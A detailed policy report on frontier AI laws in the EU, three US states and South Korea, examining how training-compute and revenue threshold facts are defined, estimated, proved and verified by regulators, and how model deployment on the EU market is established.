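# Who establishes the facts that trigger stricter duties for frontier AI

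## Which facts trigger stricter duties, and what does it mean to establish them?

Frontier AI laws place special duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have each enacted one since 2024. The heavier duties in these laws, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only when a certain fact, called a threshold fact in this report, is true of a company or its model. For example, the company may have used more than a set amount of computation in training or earned more than a set revenue. Threshold facts often concern what happened inside a data centre, which the developer can inspect but the regulator usually cannot, so it matters a good deal who establishes them.

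### One dispute, four steps

Suppose a developer tells the European Commission, the EU's regulator for these models, that it trained a new model with 9.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, 6% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Commission officials know roughly how many chips the developer rented and for how long, and they suspect that the true total is above the threshold. The two sides could disagree about four different things.

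They may disagree about the measurement, meaning how many operations the chips performed. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure a total, while FLOP per second measure speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's guide, mistakenly gives the Korean threshold in operations "per second", which would make it a fact about a machine rather than a model.

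They may also agree on every log but disagree about what counts as training compute. Training compute is the number of FLOP that went into training a model, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports no agreed standard for which operations to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. EU law counts all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Suppose the developer accurately reports 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, but used another 4 × 10²³ on fine-tuning and 5 × 10²³ on synthetic data. Under the EU definition, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the threshold.

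American courts have already handled a similar dispute about motors. In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that the words "small electric motor" in an energy statute covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small. Neither side disputed any motor's horsepower. A federal court sided with the department in 2011, because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024). According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, a court today would compare the two readings itself unless it found that Congress had left the definition to the agency. A regulator could therefore lose a case over a definition even if its measurements were correct.

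Suppose everyone accepts the count of 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The count creates no duty until the law attaches a conclusion to it. In the EU AI Act, that conclusion is about capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and a model with such capabilities is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The developer could accept the count and still argue that its model lacks those capabilities. The laws of the three American states almost eliminate this step, because they define a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier model" regardless of its performance.

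The duties themselves come last. In the EU, they include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. Developers and regulators can argue about these duties too, after the threshold question is settled.

### The vocabulary of proof

A fact-finder settles the disputed total. This is the body whose conclusion about a disputed fact counts in law unless another body overturns it, and it could be a regulator, a tribunal or a court. The burden of proof is a separate rule that determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the matter open. Lost or ambiguous logs therefore hurt whichever side carries the burden, whether that is the developer or the regulator.

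The standard of proof is how convinced the fact-finder must be before it treats a fact as established. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets both the burden and the standard of proof, though only for lawsuits by whistleblowers. An employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that reporting a danger contributed to a reprisal, such as dismissal. The burden then moves to the developer, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

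The standard of proof binds the fact-finder, while the standard of review determines how closely a court later re-examines the finding. A presumption applies while the fact-finder is still deciding. Once someone shows one fact, the fact-finder treats another as true unless the affected party rebuts it. The 10²⁵ rule is a presumption, so the Commission does not have to prove capability by testing the model. This also gives parties a reason to dispute the compute count.

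### The thresholds in force or enacted

The three state laws define a frontier model and a "large frontier developer" in nearly the same words. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both follow California's definitions. California's law took effect first, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives its effective date. The effective date of South Korea's law comes from *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

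| Law | Training compute | Revenue or users | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (raises a presumption) | No revenue figure; 10,000 registered business users is one sign of wide reach | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027 |
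| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, alongside other criteria | No figure for the safety duties | 22 January 2026 |

The compute threshold has a different legal effect in each system. In the EU, reaching it is sufficient for a model to be covered, subject to rebuttal, but not necessary, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. In the American states, reaching it is both necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model. In South Korea, it is necessary but not sufficient. ZwillGen explains that a system must meet all the criteria, and the US government's International Trade Administration lists the others as the use of state-of-the-art technology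 and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A presidential decree sets the number, and the draft described in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* paired it with criteria that officials publish by notice.

State laws add a second tier based on revenue. In California, a developer above the compute threshold but with revenue under $500 million must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must write and follow a safety framework, and only they face the statute's civil penalties. The revenue figure covers the preceding calendar year and includes every company under common control, so a dispute about who controls an affiliate could decide whether the penalties apply.

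California and New York cover a developer that has started a training run and "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. During that run, whether the developer meets the threshold depends partly on its plans, and the relevant evidence is a budget or an internal memo. The Illinois definition omits the words about intention, so it is less clear when a developer whose run is still under way comes within the law. The three texts are otherwise so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. One count of operations could decide a developer's status in all three states, but different authorities would examine it in each.

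### Why legislators chose compute

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), sorts possible triggers into four categories: properties of the developer (such as headcount), the resources used in development (such as compute), the model (such as its score on a test of hacking skill), and the model's impact (such as its number of users). The report advises legislators to start from the law's purpose, then ask when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

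A developer estimates compute before training starts, if only to plan its spending, whereas test results arrive after training and user numbers after release. This timing matters because a duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns only after the model is on sale that the duty applies. Compute is also easier to measure than the other triggers, although the lack of a standard definition somewhat weakens that claim.

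Outside checking depends on which facts can be confirmed and who has access to the records. Companies that run data centres may be able to confirm how much computing a customer used, but somebody needs access to their records, and no one can similarly confirm the size of a private training dataset. Without any outside check, the developer alone decides whether the law applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York under which that arrangement produced "widespread null compliance", because firms can decide that a rule written for them does not cover them. The California Legislature responded to this warning in SB 53. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with a preference for simple ones that developers can apply early and outside parties can verify.

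Compute is also somewhat related to what legislators care about. As developers increase compute, data and model size together, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high compute threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes for reasons like these that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

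### What compute misses

The trouble is that compute stands in for capability, and capability in turn stands in for risk. Either link can give way.

Useful abilities do not always improve smoothly with training compute, even though prediction error may. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and ability. One estimate in the same article equates their improvement to doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for 27 months, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with about an eighth as much compute, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the new model.

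A fixed threshold can also come to cover too much. When President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 executive order (since revoked), the most capable models had used at most about half that. Training compute for notable models was then growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling about every six months. US export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem. Officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, ordinary machines caught up, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly. The metric itself eventually became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years.

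A model's risk depends on more than its capability. It also depends on how the developer releases the model and how many people come to rely on it, which training compute does not measure. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different media need very different amounts of compute, and that developers now shift computing from training to the moment when a model answers a question. They also mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Someone must then define whether any of the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total. They conclude that training compute "should not be used alone" and works best, if at all, as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply.

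Supporters of compute thresholds say much the same, so the two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Neither settles what should come after the filter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, but the bill defines a frontier model by compute alone. Its extra criterion, revenue, is a property of the developer. The report discouraged triggers of that type because small companies can build influential models, and it gave China's DeepSeek as an example. The bill's approach is still defensible, because the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies and the report itself recommended matching thresholds to their purpose. SB 53 also mostly requires disclosure, so a crude filter does less damage than it would if it triggered a ban.

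### From counting to judging

Threshold facts range from those people can count to those they have to judge. Revenue is at the countable end because accountants have settled conventions for measuring it. Training compute is almost as countable once its definition is fixed. Capability takes considerably more judgment, and *Legal Considerations* suggests that risk takes even more, because the science of testing models for safety is in its infancy.

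Two competent engineers who apply the same definition to the same logs should get nearly the same total. When a trigger can be counted this way, a regulator, a court or an auditor would probably reach the same answer if each had the records, so the practical problem is getting them. Two competent evaluators may well disagree about whether the same model's capabilities are "high impact", because they have to choose the tests, how hard to push the model, and what score is high enough. No record settles a question about capability or systemic risk, and in a close case the outcome can depend on who finds the facts.

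The drafts of SB 1047 show how much can depend on a few words. A version from May 2024 covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations did in 2024. That test required a judgement about capability, and an agency that tried to turn it into a yearly figure without clear authority would have risked a lawsuit. The final version replaced the test with a cost floor of $100 million "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the company with the most to gain from a low figure would make the first assessment. An outsider with market prices and a record of the computing used could check the company's arithmetic, but there would have been little arithmetic to check if the developer had been assessing capability instead.

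## How accurately can training compute be established, and who can check it?

Developers calculate a model's training compute rather than measuring it directly, using either the chips that trained it or the size of the model and its training data. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs can be wrong, and people disagree about which computation to include in the total.

### Two ways to count

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

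C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reached on average. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), puts typical utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60%. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* without adopting the views in it. A separate paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*.

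The assumed utilisation alone can determine whether a model's estimated compute crosses a threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the compute behind an unnamed image model from the 200,000 chip-hours listed on its model card. Assuming a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, they calculate about 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. That is just above 10²³, a lower threshold that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At 45% utilisation, the estimate would be 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, just below that threshold.

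A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 performs close to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A regulator who applied the 8-bit speed to a run that mostly used 16-bit numbers would nearly double the total. When a chip uses several formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the speed of the smallest format, accepting that the result may be too high.

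The architecture-based method needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model used to process a given piece of text. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. Processing a token requires about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, and developers count only those.

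Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, for outsiders to try the formula. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. The formula leaves out the computation the model uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of each training text. Including it brings the total to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference that Erben and colleagues put at about 6%. The difference is small because only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, while most of it used texts of about 8,000.

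The hardware figures are consistent with this total. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They would need 136 days at 20% utilisation and 45 days at 60%. Large training runs usually take two to four months, so all three durations are plausible, and the number of chips alone cannot confirm the total.

A 6% error would not bring a model at four times the threshold below it, but it could matter to the developer in the earlier example, who reported 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. If that figure came from the short formula and the model needed the same correction as Llama, the fuller count would be about 1.004 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

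The factor of six also has exceptions. Parameters that a developer freezes during fine-tuning require four operations per token instead of six. For networks that store each parameter in a single bit, Erben and colleagues suggest a factor as low as 0.16, based on energy savings rather than a count of operations. The European Commission wants developers to count all operations equally, whatever the number format. A developer that adopted 0.16 might therefore report less than a thirtieth of what the Commission expects.

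### How large is the error?

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jaime Sevilla and others, who found that the methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. In the 23-model comparison, however, a gap one standard deviation above the average is already a factor of 2.08, so the factor of two is safer to use as a rule of thumb than as a guaranteed maximum.

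To reduce the error, the study proposes that developers report both estimates and that the regulator average them. The main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), but the annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower. Suppose the two methods give 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10²⁴, so only the geometric mean would put the model over the EU threshold.

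The European Commission asks for less and lets developers use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. A developer that reports 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP meets the accuracy standard if the true total is between 6.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.22 × 10²⁵. If a developer reports between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The margin does not change the threshold, and what a report in this range proves depends on who has the burden of proof.

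The margin exists partly because developers may have to estimate before training ends. Erben and colleagues describe how the estimate improves as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows roughly how large the model will be and how many chips it can get, but the total is still very uncertain. Small test runs in the last weeks before training narrow the estimate. Once the developer has fixed the configuration and committed the chips, usually days or weeks before pre-training, it can predict the total with high confidence. The final figure is available only after training ends.

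For a developer with complete records, a 30% allowance for error is generous, at about five times the gap in the Llama example. An outsider who has to guess the inputs would often be off by more than 30%.

### What belongs in the total

For the lower thresholds, the European Commission counts only computing that directly changes the model's parameters. The wider definition described earlier, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data, applies only to the 10²⁵ threshold.

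The Commission's page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models. These are probably a mistake rather than evidence of a revision, because the law firm describes the same 10²³ criterion as the 2025 text and mentions no change to the counting rules. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines when technology or court rulings make that necessary.

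The table compares the wider definition with the one the Joint Research Centre study proposes. "Out" means that developers don't have to include the work.

| Computing work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | In | In |
| Generating synthetic data that stay private | In, along with discarded samples | Out, if other models could reuse the data |
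| Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible | Out | Out, if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a separate model that teaches or scores the main one | Out | Usually out, though running that model can be in |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Out | Out |
| Failed experiments | Out | Out |

The definitions also differ for models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains two models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and joins them as experts inside a larger one. The Commission counts the compute used for both, which comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the highest figure among the component models, here 6 × 10²⁴, because they doubt that joining models creates many new abilities. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if anyone does.

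Their study would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items, as long as these make up less than 20% of the total. The reasoning is that compute thresholds work on the scale of powers of ten, so an error of this size rarely matters. That is true for most models, but not for those close to a threshold. In the earlier example, fine-tuning and synthetic data came to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 9% of the total, but without them the model would not have crossed the threshold.

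### A case that turns on synthetic data

Another invented developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. However, the developer generated ten trillion of those tokens with a larger model that has 200 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the larger model is not being trained. Generating the synthetic tokens therefore took 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

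If the developer keeps the synthetic text private, the European Commission counts both parts and the model is over the threshold. If the text is publicly accessible, the developer may leave out the 4 × 10²⁴, which lowers the total to 6.3 × 10²⁴ even though the model and its abilities are the same.

In the private case, the developer would also have to count text it generated but discarded. If it had generated 20 trillion tokens and kept the best 10 trillion, the total would rise to 1.43 × 10²⁵.

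The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This reason applies better to a developer that collects text from the web than to one that generated the text itself and knows how much compute that took, but the wording seems to cover both. A developer near the threshold could therefore try to avoid the presumption by publishing its dataset. The annex with the counting rules does not define "publicly accessible", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers data that people must pay for, or data that the developer publishes only after training. Anyone can check whether a dataset is online, but they would need the developer's records to confirm that the model was trained on it.

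The answer would be 6.3 × 10²⁴ in both cases under Erben and colleagues' proposed framework. They count compute if it directly updates the model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. Their example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. They would count the search because the resulting positions suited the program at its current strength and would have been much less useful to another program.

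The study treats stored synthetic text differently because a developer can reuse it for other models. The compute used to produce it is also hard to determine. One developer may keep one sample in ten and another one in a hundred, so two identical texts can take very different amounts of compute to produce. A developer that buys its data may not know how much compute the seller used. The study gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

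Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their view. The Commission's guidelines follow the recital, but they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that relied on the study in court would have to explain why the court should disregard an example the legislature chose. The study's practical objections are strongest for purchased data and much weaker when a developer generated the data on its own chips and can look up how much compute that took.

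### Who holds the evidence

The developer has most of the information needed to establish training compute. Its logs show how many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation, and its engineers know how many parameters and tokens they used. Only the developer's records can reliably separate training from other work on the same chips, as the legal definition requires. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computing resources and energy consumption among the things developers must document and show on request to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's first formal requests, late that month, concerned safety, security and copyright.

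Free open-source models can be exempt from this documentation duty unless they are classed as posing systemic risk. A developer that believes its open model falls just below the threshold may therefore not have to document the figures needed to check this. Anyone can count an open model's parameters, so the missing figure is mainly the amount of training data.

A developer that keeps every log it can will still have gaps in its records. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole run instead of a separate log for each chip. When several programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much of the chip each one uses. A developer that generates data with another company's model over the internet cannot see the logs of the chips that ran the model.

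A regulator can check the developer's records against each other, for example by comparing the two estimates with the electricity the run used. The study would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That test would expose a very large misstatement but miss a developer that trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 20% less. A developer that falsified all its figures consistently would also pass, because it supplied every number being compared.

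If a developer rents its chips, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure can supply independent figures. They already record which chips each customer used, and for how long, for billing. These records set an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done. Reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers takes about 4.7 million H100 chip-hours at 60% utilisation and about 14 million at 20%. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both figures. A bill for 2 million chip-hours is therefore good evidence that the customer stayed below the threshold, provided it had no other chips. A bill for 9 million is inconclusive. Even a bill for 20 million would not prove much if the customer used most of those hours to answer its users' questions instead of for training.

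This check is not independent when the same company is both developer and cloud provider, as with Google. The EU would also have trouble obtaining the records, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily request records from their cloud providers and submit them as proof. This would help honest developers near the threshold, who have a reason to request them.

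Information about chip inventories is easier to get, since companies sometimes announce large purchases. Meta said in 2024 that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Using all of them to train one model at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours. The inventory shows that Meta could train such a model, but not how much compute went into any particular one. Regulators can use inventories mainly to decide which companies to ask.

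### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains the best-known public estimates of training compute. When the Commission's guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be above it. Epoch therefore could not say with confidence that nearly two in five of these models had passed the threshold.

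Closed models are harder to estimate, because their developers publish neither the parameters nor the amount of training data. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, the figures in circulation for models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class are estimates for this reason. GPT-4, for example, was reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100 chips. An outsider who knew only that, and assumed a run of two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation, would get a total anywhere from 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be below or above the EU threshold. Real estimates draw on more evidence and are usually narrower, but they still depend on guesses about the missing inputs.

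Outside estimates of training compute are probably even less certain for the closed models released in 2026. Developers have been moving compute from pre-training to later stages, about which they publish even less. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that is unusually open about its methods, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later training. Outsiders also cannot see how much private synthetic data a company generated, including data it threw away, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it.

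In the EU, this uncertainty matters less for the largest models because they are well above the 10²⁵ threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was already at nearly four times the threshold in 2024, and a model estimated at ten times the threshold would still exceed it if the estimate were off by a factor of two. The uncertainty matters more for models near 10²⁵, or near the 10²⁶ thresholds in the United States and South Korea. If an outside estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁶ could be off by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶, which is a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold.

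It is also unclear how many models are close to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Erben and colleagues forecast how many would exceed it at three dates up to August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

### Declared and undeclared training runs

When a developer declares a training run, the regulator knows whom to ask and has a compute figure to check. To find an undeclared run, the regulator first has to find out who had enough chips, and then whether any of them trained a model above the threshold without reporting it.

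One proposal, which borrows from the rules against money laundering, would require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Providers could also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order included a version of this proposal for foreign customers. A customer can get around such a rule by splitting its work among several providers, unless the providers share their totals.

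Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters. The same executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster a tenth of that size could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation, so an EU map would need to include much smaller clusters than the American order did. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal an unreported data centre, but Erben and colleagues consider such monitoring intrusive and would use it only as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

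Even if a developer hides how much compute it used, regulators can test any model it sells. Test scores tend to rise with compute, so a score far above what the reported compute would predict can justify an inquiry. It doesn't prove that the developer underreported, because better algorithms or training on a stronger model's outputs could also explain the score.

An employee may be the best source on a hidden training run, or on the true size of a declared one, because an employee, unlike a cloud bill, can explain what the chips were doing. By late July 2026 the Commission had opened a channel for whistleblowers to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

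### How far hardware checks have come

In principle, equipment in the data centre could measure training compute, so that nobody would have to rely on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips and used published work, not new tests, to rate how close each one is to practical use. The review found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

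Regulators could use only the less precise mechanisms today. Cloud billing records are already available. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of electricity use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The users in those tests were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested cases where a developer disguises its training as other work, and accuracy falls when the developer spreads a run across several providers.

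Electricity meters can show that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training an AI model or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Without a known false-alarm rate, regulators would find it hard to base a decision on electricity records alone.

A meter on the chip itself would measure compute more directly. H100 chips already contain counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Software can access them through the chip's firmware, and they offer little protection against a developer that wants to alter the reading. Researchers have proposed more secure designs, such as a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate that leading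 chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, when the review appeared, such meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. They would count operations more reliably than a developer's logs, but someone would still have to decide which operations count under the law.

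## How are deployment and reach established?

A regulator can observe deployment more easily than training compute. Developers train models out of public view, but a model that outsiders can use leaves evidence, such as an app store listing or a price list. Disputes tend to be about what that evidence means in law: whether the developer has supplied the model in the EU, which company in a group did so, and who counts as a user.

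Deployment matters most under EU law. The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the three American state laws, a company can become a frontier developer without releasing a model.

### When is a model on the EU market?

Placing on the market means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A free model can qualify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can place a model on the market, for example, by offering it through a software library, a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send requests to the model. The developer can also upload the model to a public repository, hand over a physical copy, install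 it on a customer's own computers, or build it into a web chatbot or mobile app.

Officials could establish most of these facts from their desks, for example by opening an account from an address in France and saving the results. A private installation at a bank is harder to detect because the evidence is a contract and delivery records, which neither the bank nor its supplier has a reason to publish.

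Because only the first supply counts, the date can be disputed too. Suppose a developer gives ten European firms free early access in March and opens the model to everyone in June. If the early access was meant to win customers, the developer probably placed the model on the market in March.

A model can also reach the EU through someone else's product. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Portugal. Once the app is on sale there, the European Commission considers the model to have been placed on the EU market and treats the American developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it does, the Brazilian company becomes the provider, even though it did not train the model and may have no way to calculate how much compute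 was used to train it.

### Does internal use count?

The last example in the Commission's list is a model used only inside the developer's company. Such a model counts as placed on the market if the internal processes it is used for are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would meet the second condition.

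The first condition is much less clear. A developer might use an unreleased model to write software for a chatbot that it sells in Europe. Its engineers could have written the software more slowly without the model, and the guidelines do not settle whether "essential" means indispensable or merely important. The evidence would be internal usage logs and employee testimony, so the regulator would depend on the developer as much as it does for training compute.

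It is also unclear whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The Act defines placing on the market as a supply, and a company that keeps a model to itself has arguably supplied nothing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 supports the Commission's side, because it exempts purely internal uses that are neither essential to a product or service for others nor harmful to anyone's rights, and that exemption would be pointless if internal use never counted. But a recital cannot override a law's articles, so a developer would have a respectable argument in court.

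### DeepSeek's denial in Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek, what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to limit the processing of Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

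The order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people inside it, whether or not they pay. When it announced the order, the Garante said its findings contradicted the companies' denial. Public evidence also supported the Garante. Apple's and Google's Italian app stores had offered the DeepSeek app until about the day before the order, and people in Italy could also use the chatbot on the web.

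A website that loads in Italy is weak evidence that it is offered to Italians. An app store listing is better evidence, because developers choose which countries' stores show their apps. A listing would probably also prove placing on the market under the AI Act. Removing the app later would not undo that, since the first supply would already have happened. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its order urgently, before completing an investigation, so the order is a weaker precedent than a court judgment.

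### Which company is the provider?

The European Commission's guidelines identify a model's provider by the name under which the model is supplied. If one company commissions a model from another and places it on the market, the commissioning company is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would decide case by case.

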